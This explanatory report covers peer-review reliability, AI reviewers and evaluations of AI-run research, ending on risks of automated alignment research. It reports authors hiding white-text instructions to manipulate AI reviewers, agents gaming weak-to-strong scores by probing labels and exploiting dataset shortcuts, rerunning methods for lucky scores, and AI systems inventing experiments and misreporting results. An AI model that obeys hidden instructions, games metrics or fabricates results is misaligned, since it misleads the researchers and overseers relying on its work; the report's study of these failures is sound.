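| Publications | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.39 |
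| Citations | 1.06 | 0.79 to 1.43 |

These intervals are consistent with no effect, but also with a 39% increase in publications or a 33% decrease. In a summary by HERC, the health economics centre at Oxford, Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, called the results inconclusive and the study a proof of concept. Applicants who missed out could also win money elsewhere, so the study measured the benefit of this grant over whatever other funding they found.

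A trial would need roughly 700 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase in publication rates, if those rates vary as much as they did in this study. The New Zealand scheme is too small for that, because the draws in its first seven rounds had only 30 losing entries. About 700 applications to the British Academy pass the threshold in a single round, though its £10,000 grants probably have a smaller effect than New Zealand's NZ$150,000 grants. The Academy has extended its trial to 2028, partly because the grants run for up to two years and a three-year trial was too short to see their results. Barnett and Clarke, who are analysing the data, also worked on the New Zealand survey, so a small group of researchers has produced much of the evidence on lotteries.

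The Volkswagen scheme allows a comparison between the jury's favourites and other good proposals. The foundation included the favourites in the lottery, so it drew from every proposal the jury considered fundable. The jury-selected and lottery-selected projects each had a 60% publication rate, and the two groups produced similar numbers of patent applications. Bischler takes this as proof that greater diversity did not reduce quality.

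This comparison is weak evidence about the jury's judgment. With about 58 projects in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 18 percentage points either way, so the jury could have been noticeably better than chance, or worse. Whether a project published anything is also a poor measure of success for a scheme that sought breakthroughs and accepted that projects might fail.

A large lottery could test reviewers more precisely if the funder recorded their scores but ignored them in the draw. Researchers could then check whether funded projects with higher scores achieved more. They could make the same comparison among the losing applicants to estimate how much of that advantage would have existed without a grant.

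## More reviewers, calibration and AI reviewers as remedies

Funders who use a lottery accept that reviewers' judgment is weak. Funders and journals can also try to improve that judgment by adding reviewers, training them, correcting their scores or using AI systems. Each of these remedies can reduce noise, but it is harder to tell whether any of them reduces the errors that reviewers share.

### The limit on averaging

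Suppose the variance of a single rating is 1 and comes from three sources:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| True quality of the work | 0.24 |
| Error that reviewers share | 0.10 |
| Noise | 0.66 |

Two reviewers of the same paper have its quality and the shared error in common, so their ratings have a correlation of 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.34, the average for journals. Averaging the ratings of k reviewers reduces only the noise, to 0.66/k. If the shared error is unrelated to quality, the squared correlation between the average and true quality is

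0.24 / (0.34 + 0.66/k)

This is the share of the variation in average ratings that comes from real differences in quality.

| Reviewers (k) | Reliability of their average | Squared correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.71 |

If eighteen reviewers scored a piece of research, another eighteen would give it a similar score, but more than a third of the variation in such scores would still be error. Adding more reviewers could not raise the share that isn't error above 0.24 / 0.34 = 0.71.

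The split is illustrative, and agreement studies cannot measure the real one. Reviewers would agree just as much if quality accounted for the whole 0.34, or if quality and shared error each accounted for 0.17, but the ceiling would be 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence from outside the reviews, such as planted errors or replications.

This also makes agreement a poor test of a remedy. If a journal could remove the shared error and change nothing else, agreement between two reviewers would fall from 0.34 to 0.27, but the squared correlation with quality for three reviewers would rise from 0.43 to 0.52, about as much as from adding two or three reviewers. If a funder instead told reviewers to count applicants' publications, and this moved 0.16 of the total variance from noise to shared error, agreement would rise from 0.34 to 0.50, but the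 squared correlation for three reviewers would fall from 0.43 to 0.36.

### Training, criteria and calibration

Erosheva and colleagues list reviewer training among the policies that could raise agreement, citing Sattler and colleagues (2015). Training might well help reviewers use a rating scale in the same way, but teaching them to find errors seems harder. In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers found 2.58 of nine serious errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third. If reviewers found errors independently, four untrained reviewers would together find 74% of the errors, while three trained ones would find 70%, even if training caused all of that gain.

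Many funders ask for separate scores on criteria such as significance and method, hoping that narrower questions will produce more consistent answers. Erosheva and colleagues cite a study of Australian grants in which reviewers agreed no better on specific criteria than on the overall score, and sometimes agreed less. A fixed formula for combining the criteria would stop two reviewers with identical criterion scores from giving different overall scores, but it would not help when their criterion scores differ.

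Statistical correction adjusts scores for reviewers who are habitually harsh or lenient. Forscher and colleagues calculated reliability both with and without counting these habits as error, which allows an estimate of the most that correction could achieve. For ratings of a proposal's significance, reaching a reliability of 0.5 takes 21 reviewers if the habits count as error and 17 if they do not, so a perfect correction would reduce the number of reviewers needed by about a fifth.

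In practice, a correction has to estimate each reviewer's harshness from the scores they gave, so a reviewer who happens to get weak proposals will look harsh. The figures of 21 and 17 imply that harshness accounts for about 18% of the variation in these scores. If reviewers score three randomly assigned proposals each, as they did in that experiment, only about 40% of the variation between their average scores reflects lasting harshness. With 22 proposals each, the share would be about 83%.

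The four Norwegian funders had roughly that many reviews per reviewer, but their reviewers differed too little in severity for a correction to matter much. The Swiss ranking model, which also corrects for harshness, changed accuracy only slightly in simulations. None of these corrections can detect harshness that all reviewers share.

### AI feedback on human reviews

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write reviews or help people write better ones. In 2025 the ICLR conference tested a system that commented on reviews rather than papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly chose papers for which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the system posted private comments pointing out vague criticisms, questions the paper already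 answered, and rude remarks. Reviewers could ignore the comments, and the people deciding on the paper did not use them.

The system commented on 18,946 reviews. Reviewers revised 27% of these, compared with 9% of reviews in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The sample included only reviews where the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions, so this result is weak evidence about the typical review. Across everyone selected for feedback, reviews grew by only 14 words more than in the control group.

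Reviewers who received feedback also wrote slightly longer replies to authors. But the acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with feedback on at least one review and 30.8% for the rest, a difference that chance could explain, and average scores did not change significantly. The comments rarely corrected a reviewer's misunderstanding, because the system could do so only by quoting a passage that proved the reviewer wrong. They mostly asked for more specific criticism, which helps authors but does not correct mistaken criticism.

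### AI reviews next to human ones

For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review in addition to at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluation, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised its own draft before writing the final version. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations.

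In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest difference, on a scale from −2 to 2, was 0.67 points for identifying technical errors. But respondents also considered AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and significance. Only 14% of the reviewers and chairs who responded said that an AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper.

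Respondents volunteered for the survey and knew which reviews came from AI. Authors liked the AI reviews more than reviewers and chairs did, perhaps because these reviews could not recommend rejection. The survey also cannot show whether the errors the AI reviews reported were real.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) instead recruited 45 scientists to assess 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from three AI systems with access to each paper's data and code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and important, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

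| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |

The comparison in the last column gives the AI reviewers an advantage, because Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper, whereas human reviewers made about nine on average. A reviewer limited to five can leave out the weakest ones. In total, the best human reviewers made 544 criticisms that passed all three tests, about twice GPT-5.2's 259.

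The scientists' judgments were noisy too. When a second scientist assessed 908 of the criticisms, the two agreed on significance with a kappa of only 0.31. They agreed on correctness 86% of the time, but kappa was only 0.28 because most criticisms were rated correct, which makes agreement by chance likely.

### How many planted errors AI reviewers find

When researchers plant errors in a paper, they don't have to rely on anyone's opinion of what is wrong with it. *FLAWS* (2025) used 713 errors, each of which undermined a key claim in a published paper. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers with one error each. Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's AAAI conference and compared their system with a single simple prompt.

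In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting important information. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. These errors ranged in subtlety from a wrong sign on a minor term in an equation to percentages that added up to more than 100.

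| Test | Errors planted | Found by the best system | Found by a weaker system |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FLAWS* | 713 | 39% | |
| *ProReviewer* | 115 | 27% | 21% |
| Biswas and colleagues | 783 | 64% | 43% |
| Litvak | 100 | 71% | 30% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 | 71% | 1% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 | 81% | 2% |

Human reviewers in the earlier trials found between a quarter and a third of serious errors, but they read different papers with different errors. Comparisons between rows have the same problem, and the tests also counted successes differently. In *FLAWS*, for example, a model could suggest ten possible locations for the error.

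The share of errors found depended heavily on the model and the instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models the same one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers. GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. A 978-line prompt raised Gemini's rate to 37% but had almost no effect on GPT-5.5's.

They also tested Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers. With the short prompt, it read each astrophysics paper and replied without doing anything else, and it found 29% of the errors. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 scripts to check calculations and found 61%. Even then, it never downloaded a cited paper to check whether the citation was accurate.

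Zubeldia and colleagues' system, Skepthical, has to retrieve the cited papers. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27% for Claude Code. Retrieval gave no clear advantage in machine learning, where the models' training already seemed to cover the literature.

A system can also fail to report an error it has found. In the AAAI test, the stage that assessed significance found 53% of the errors of that type, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%. *ProReviewer* reports similar cases, in which the system noted an error in its log but left it out of the review.

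### False alarms

A reviewer can find more errors by making more comments. In Litvak's test, the version of GPT-5.5 that found 71 errors made 512 comments on ten papers, about 51 per paper. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were correct. An editor who had to check all 51 comments on a paper would save little work.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by having the systems review copies of the papers without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the comments were clearly false, but that figure includes many general remarks, which are rarely false. Among the leading models' comments on mathematics, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Mathematical objections from AI reviewers therefore need checking before anyone acts on them.

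Even these figures depend mostly on AI judges. Zubeldia and colleagues checked the mathematical objections with a component of Skepthical, which may have helped Skepthical get one of the lower false-alarm rates. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study considered 14 to 18% of AI criticisms incorrect or unclear, so false alarms may be more common than the AI judges found.

### Errors that AI reviewers share

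Getting more reviews by running the same model again may add very little. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on the same papers and found no additional errors, though he did not try settings that make their answers more varied. Combining different systems helped more. The best single system found 71 errors, and all eleven together found 93. Litvak concludes that the models' errors are only partly correlated.

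The eleven AI systems' misses are still strongly correlated. Together the systems found 93 of the 100 errors, but they would almost certainly have found all 100 if they had missed errors independently. Three independent systems with the detection rates of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (71%, 60% and 42%) would also have found about 93.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted both the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions and the details of their preregistration (a public plan filed before the study). Without these, a reader cannot tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked. Human reviewers are also poor at noticing missing information, so adding them to the panel might not solve this problem.

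Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped more than human reviewers' did. They paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another reviewer of the same paper. When both reviewers were AI systems, 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with 3% when both were human. These percentages exaggerate the gap because AI reviews contained only about four criticisms each, while human reviews contained about nine. On average, an AI criticism had 0.9 matches in another AI review and a human criticism had 0.3 in another human review, so the overlap was about three times as high rather than seven.

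An AI reviewer overlapped much less with a human reviewer than with another AI reviewer, and about a quarter of the AI criticisms appeared in no human review. This is the best argument for panels that include both. If AI and human scores each had the variances in the first table, but the errors AI reviewers share were unrelated to those human reviewers share, averaging a large AI panel with a large human one would halve the variance from shared error. The ceiling would rise from 0.71 to 0.24 / 0.29 = 0.83.

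That assumes AI scores reflect quality as well as human scores do, which is doubtful. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) report that AI scores for ICLR papers correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI scores were also higher, averaging 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for human reviewers. Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors partly cancel out because different people make different mistakes, whereas models trained on similar data probably share theirs.

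Human reviewers may also be less independent of one another than they look. Detection software classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews submitted to the ICLR conference in 2026 as written by AI. If two reviewers of a paper submit reviews written by the same model, the second review adds little independent judgment.

### How authors can influence AI reviewers

Baumann and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers would give a paper a higher score if only the writing changed. They gave a language model 60 ICLR papers with an AI review of each, and asked it to rewrite the papers without doing new research. The rewriting cost about 25 cents per paper. Across 24 combinations of prompts and models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

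The rewritten papers used more emphatic words such as "robust" and more cautious ones such as "may". Some also contained new interpretations that the results did not support. The increase in scores may have been partly deserved, because clearer writing can make a paper better, and human reviewers may reward it too. But rewriting raised the scores from all three reviewing models, so averaging them would not remove the advantage.

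Authors can also hide instructions to an AI reviewer in a paper, for example as white text on a white background. Human readers won't see the text, but a model that extracts it may follow the instructions. Baumann and colleagues cite reports of researchers using invisible text to get favourable reviews. Most conferences forbid this and reject any paper in which they find it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that AI review systems, including the one it introduces, often fail when authors openly try to manipulate them. A trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on every copy, whereas flattering one human reviewer doesn't influence the others.

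### A better standard than human scores

Researchers have often judged AI reviewers by whether they give the same scores or verdicts as people. *ReviewerToo* (2025), for example, reports that several AI reviewers combined matched ICLR's decisions more closely than a single one did. Kim and colleagues object that human verdicts are too inconsistent for this purpose, citing the two NeurIPS experiments. Two reviews can also recommend the same decision for different reasons.

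Judging an AI system by how well it matches human scores also rewards it for copying human errors. Two hypothetical systems and the variances from the first table illustrate the problem. One system judges quality perfectly, and the other gives the average score of an unlimited number of human reviewers, including their shared error.

| Imaginary AI system | Correlation with one human reviewer | Correlation with the average of three |
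|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge of quality | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Copy of the human consensus | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The copy wins both comparisons, although the other system is never wrong. A system that matches human scores better may therefore be a worse judge of research.

A very low correlation with human scores is still a bad sign. If quality were the only reason different AI models' scores agreed, those scores should correlate with a human reviewer's at about √(0.49 × 0.24) = 0.34, more than twice the 0.15 that Baumann and colleagues observed. The models' agreement therefore probably reflects a good deal besides quality. The 0.34 estimate depends on the illustrative split, and it would be lower if human scores contained less information about quality.

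*Beyond Imitation* recommends testing whether AI reviewers find errors. A good test would use errors of different types and severity, include copies without the errors to measure false alarms, and give the same papers to human reviewers. It could also include versions of a paper that differ only in style, since wording should not change a reviewer's judgment of the science.

Conferences are now running experiments on how AI affects real reviews. Baumann and colleagues describe one at NeurIPS in 2026, where the organisers randomly assign reviewers who volunteered for the experiment to work without AI, with an AI assistant they can use freely, or with more structured AI help. Area chairs judge the reviews without knowing which group they came from. The experiment will show which reviews the chairs prefer, but it cannot show which reviewers are right, because the papers have no known errors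 to check the reviews against.

Planted errors may differ from the ones researchers make. Litvak suggests estimating how common each type of real error is from the number that AI reviewers find. If they catch 10% of planted errors of one type and find five such errors in real papers, those papers probably contain about 50. People would have to confirm that the five errors were real. The method also fails for errors that no system finds, such as the seven omissions, because finding none in real papers wouldn't let anyone estimate how many there are.

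Planted errors can test whether reviewers notice mistakes, but not whether they can tell which research is important. Testing that would require recording AI and human judgments when the work is new and comparing both with what later research shows. Replication can settle within a year or two whether a finding holds up, but a paper's importance may take much longer to become clear.

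## How research done by AI has been judged so far

Research done by AI is easiest to judge when a computer can score the result. In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published two studies of this kind. Both used automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and report research on making AI systems behave as intended. Researchers have asked experts to rate work that a computer can't score, or have submitted it to ordinary peer review.

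### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, known as weak-to-strong supervision, by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. Some of those labels are wrong, and the aim is for the strong model to outdo its teacher instead of copying its mistakes. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

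PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher accuracy is 60%, the student accuracy is 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using about 800 hours of agent time and $18,000.

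Those two figures probably exaggerate the agents' lead. The people only adapted existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and check their score as often as they liked. The researchers acknowledge that unlimited checking let the agents use the test data to guide their work, so part of the 0.97 may reflect lucky runs or quirks of that dataset.

The agents also raised their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, which let them label answers without using the weak model. In coding, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some agents found the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, and when the researchers blocked some, the agents found others.

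A PGR score cannot distinguish a legitimate method from a trick, because both can raise it. Testing on different problems did not always expose the tricks, since some also worked on the harder mathematics and coding questions that the researchers had set aside. A method that exploits a flaw in one dataset will also work on another with the same flaw.

The agents' best method for rating chatbot replies also worked on new tasks in mathematics and coding, but another method worked only in mathematics. The researchers tried a third method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4, and it gained half a point, within the margin of error. They suspect that the signal they drew from the larger model was not good enough.

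### Ten faults measured by benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how well agents running Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten faults in language models. These included deception, telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy) and complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks). For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours devising ways to retrain a small open model, and each attempt was scored on three to five public benchmarks.

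On each benchmark, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed. A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives uneven progress a lower score. Closing half the gap on each of two benchmarks gives 0.5, but closing 90% on one and 10% on the other gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3.

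For each fault, the researchers kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the original model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The researchers then applied one leading method per fault to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. The same methods also did better in almost every comparison under Petri, an auditing tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it to invent conversations that might provoke the fault, then graded the model's behaviour. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because gains did not generalise when agents optimised for only one.

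The study provides less evidence about side effects. Every method had to pass a check on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, but the check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, although they all made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

The researchers also recruited 28 people who had at least a year's experience in AI safety and had written a paper on a relevant fault. They spent up to eight hours developing their ideas and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

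Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison between people and AI, because the people could not see their results and revise their ideas. The scoring rule also disadvantages anyone with a single attempt, since a method scores zero if it fails to improve even one benchmark. For three of the seven faults, no human idea passed the capability check with a score above zero.

The agents also had far more chances to score well by luck. Their best method had the highest of about 150 scores, whereas people submitted only about four ideas per fault. If all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only by noise, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average and the best of four about 1.0. The held-out tests show that the agents' methods worked, but the researchers did not use them to compare the agents with people.

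A monitor looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, the monitor and the agents all ran Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots, and 39 is best treated as a minimum.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score in this experiment, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

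Other developers also use benchmarks to judge AI research. Nam, Yoon and colleagues claim in *ScientistTwo* (2026) that Google Cloud's research agent beat the best published result on 86 of 107 problems. They reran its code to confirm the scores and checked that all 1,814 references in its papers existed. These checks can expose invented numbers, but neither they nor a higher score shows that a problem was worth working on.

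### Ideas rated before and after the experiments

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in language processing to write one research proposal each. An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all of them in one style so that the wording would not reveal the source, and 79 experts rated them blind.

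The experts rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84. The overall scores did not differ significantly, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas. The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best, since 37 of the 49 researchers thought of theirs on the spot. On average, the researchers ranked the ideas they submitted around the top 43% of their own past ideas.

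The experts disagreed more than conference reviewers do. The researchers split the reviewers of each idea in half and checked whether the two halves agreed on which ideas were in the top or bottom quarter. The halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 66% at NeurIPS in 2021 and 50% by chance. However, much of this noise averaged out over the 298 reviews, and the AI ideas' lead on novelty was statistically significant.

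A follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether the ideas led to good research. It randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the core method. A new group of 58 experts then rated the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

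| Average rating (1–10) | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up below the human ideas, but with only 19 human and 24 AI projects, that final difference could be due to chance. The researchers found significant differences on most measures when they counted all 181 reviews separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent.

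Luck in the first ratings can explain only a small part of the fall. The 24 AI ideas started with an average overall score of 5.38, while the full sets of AI ideas in the first study averaged 4.83 and 5.32. If the 24 had fallen only because their first reviewers were generous, their average should have dropped by about half a point at most, but it dropped by two points.

The written comments suggest a better explanation. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they could see that it barely beat a simple alternative or that the experiment lacked a proper comparison. Some AI proposals had also called for studies with native speakers or other experts, but the people running the experiments used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out the six affected ideas did not change the conclusions.

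The first experts therefore largely shared the same error. On average, they rated the AI ideas 0.8 points higher overall, and adding more reviewers would probably have confirmed that lead instead of correcting it. The second ratings were still opinions, but from people who had seen the results.

### Experts grading work on their own question

In the summer of 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues had experts judge complete papers by AI agents (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). They took the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One submission was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resemble its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional money for computing. Researchers who had written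 the original papers then graded the results on the NeurIPS scale.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the programming and run hundreds of experiments almost without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the ones the authors had started with. But the agents dropped those hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

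Both graders also found the writing hard to follow and saw little new in the papers. Both papers exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Neither agent had spent half of its $3,000, although both judged their papers not good enough.

The agents knew this because they had asked AI reviewers, including another copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds, that copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults the experts later found. But it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, did recommend accepting early drafts. Nam and colleagues cite high ratings from the same tool as evidence that ScientistTwo's papers are better than the average paper accepted at leading conferences.

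The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the study's organisers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves rapidly. Bias could have lowered the scores, but it cannot explain the tiny datasets or the excess pages. A rerun of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems, though that agent found a real dataset and used up its budget in two days.

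Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at such work. Because both papers were poor, the study also cannot show how well graders would recognise a good answer that differed from their own. Its main strength is that people who had spent months on a question could identify missing experiments that a reviewer with a few hours might overlook.

### AI-written papers in peer review

The Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners submitted three papers to ordinary reviewers at a workshop of the 2025 ICLR conference. Their system, The AI Scientist, wrote the papers using several language models, including reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 to revise its drafts. The workshop's organisers had agreed to the experiment and told reviewers that some of the 43 submissions were AI-written, but not which ones.

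One of three AI-generated papers submitted to a workshop received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that the organisers would very probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned from the start. The other two papers fell short of acceptance. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At a 70% rate, at least one of three typical papers would be accepted 97% of the time. The team had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage.

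The successful paper reported that a change to how a network is trained did not help it combine familiar parts in new ways. Reviewers liked the clear negative result but wanted a better reason for expecting the change to work. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) also checked the paper themselves. They report in *The AI Scientist-v2* that it did not make clear which part of the network the change affected, some figure captions were wrong, and the datasets may have overlapped. If test examples also appear in the training data, a network can score well by remembering them. The team concluded that one of the three papers was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference.

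Other companies have reported more acceptances, but with more human help. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), reviewers for an AI conference in April 2025 accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from Autoscience Institute, without knowing Carl had written them. People contributed to the papers to varying degrees. Kirgis and colleagues report that Zochi, a system from the company Intology, had a paper accepted for the main programme of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer its reviewers.

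Kirgis and colleagues object that developers can submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of having at least one accepted. Sakana AI's team avoided this problem by reporting the results of all three of its submissions and submitting nowhere else. An acceptance rate is informative only if the developer also reveals how many papers it discarded before submission.

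### Flaws that the manuscript hides

Reviewers also miss faults that a simple search would reveal. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025, about 1%, contained fabricated citations, although three to five experts had reviewed each one. It attributes these citations to authors who used language models to help them write and did not check the output. The papers were not fully automated, but an automated system can make the same mistake in many more papers.

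Some fabricated results are harder to detect. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) examines papers from a system that extends published work. Several described additional experiments that the system had never run, even though its instructions forbade this. The fabricated results were usually in secondary analyses, where readers are less likely to question them. The papers also drew conclusions that their figures did not support. A careful reviewer can catch those by checking the figures, but can't tell from a plausible description alone whether an experiment was run.

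*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) collects several audits of AI-run research. In one, Beel and colleagues (2025) found that five of twelve experiments had failed and that four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers.

Agents' logs make such problems easier to find. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs and code and found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misreported results. The main agent had caught all five before the final draft, so there was no sign of them in the papers. The researchers could also see from the logs how early the agents had given up on their best ideas.

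Luo and colleagues (2026; also described in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*) measured how much such records help audits find hidden errors of method in research by two AI systems. They used a balanced set of cases, some with planted errors. Audits based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. With records of the work, accuracy rose to 81.5% (kappa rose from 0.07 to 0.63).

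## What weak judgment implies for automated alignment research

AI agents have so far done best at research that a computer can score. The paper version of the study of ten faults, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), says that its results may not hold for open-ended research that is hard to supervise. It cites *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong case that a dangerous system is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* describes an earlier argument by John Wentworth that plausible but poor AI work ("slop") is more likely to lead to catastrophe than deliberate deception is.

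### How an automated programme could go wrong

Bowkis and colleagues start from a plan that several researchers have proposed in some form. A developer uses its current AI agents, working with human researchers, to work out how to make the next, more capable agents safe. The programme ends in an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate how likely the next system is to be safe to deploy. By "safe" they mean that the system is not scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the system, which then helps to assess its own successor.

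They assume that the first agents are not scheming, so none of them sabotages the research. They also set aside the case in which the programme finds no solution and everyone knows it. That leaves the case in which the developer wrongly believes it has succeeded.

The argument depends on the kind of work the programme involves. Some research tasks have clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. Others are "fuzzy", meaning they lack such criteria. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge, since anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgment of it is systematically flawed, meaning that people share the same errors rather than erring at random.

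Alignment research contains several such tasks. Nobody can safely test a possibly dangerous system by putting it where it could do serious harm, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on models they have trained to misbehave. They then have to judge how far the results apply to the real system. They also have to combine many uncertain results into one estimate and decide which lines of research deserve more work.

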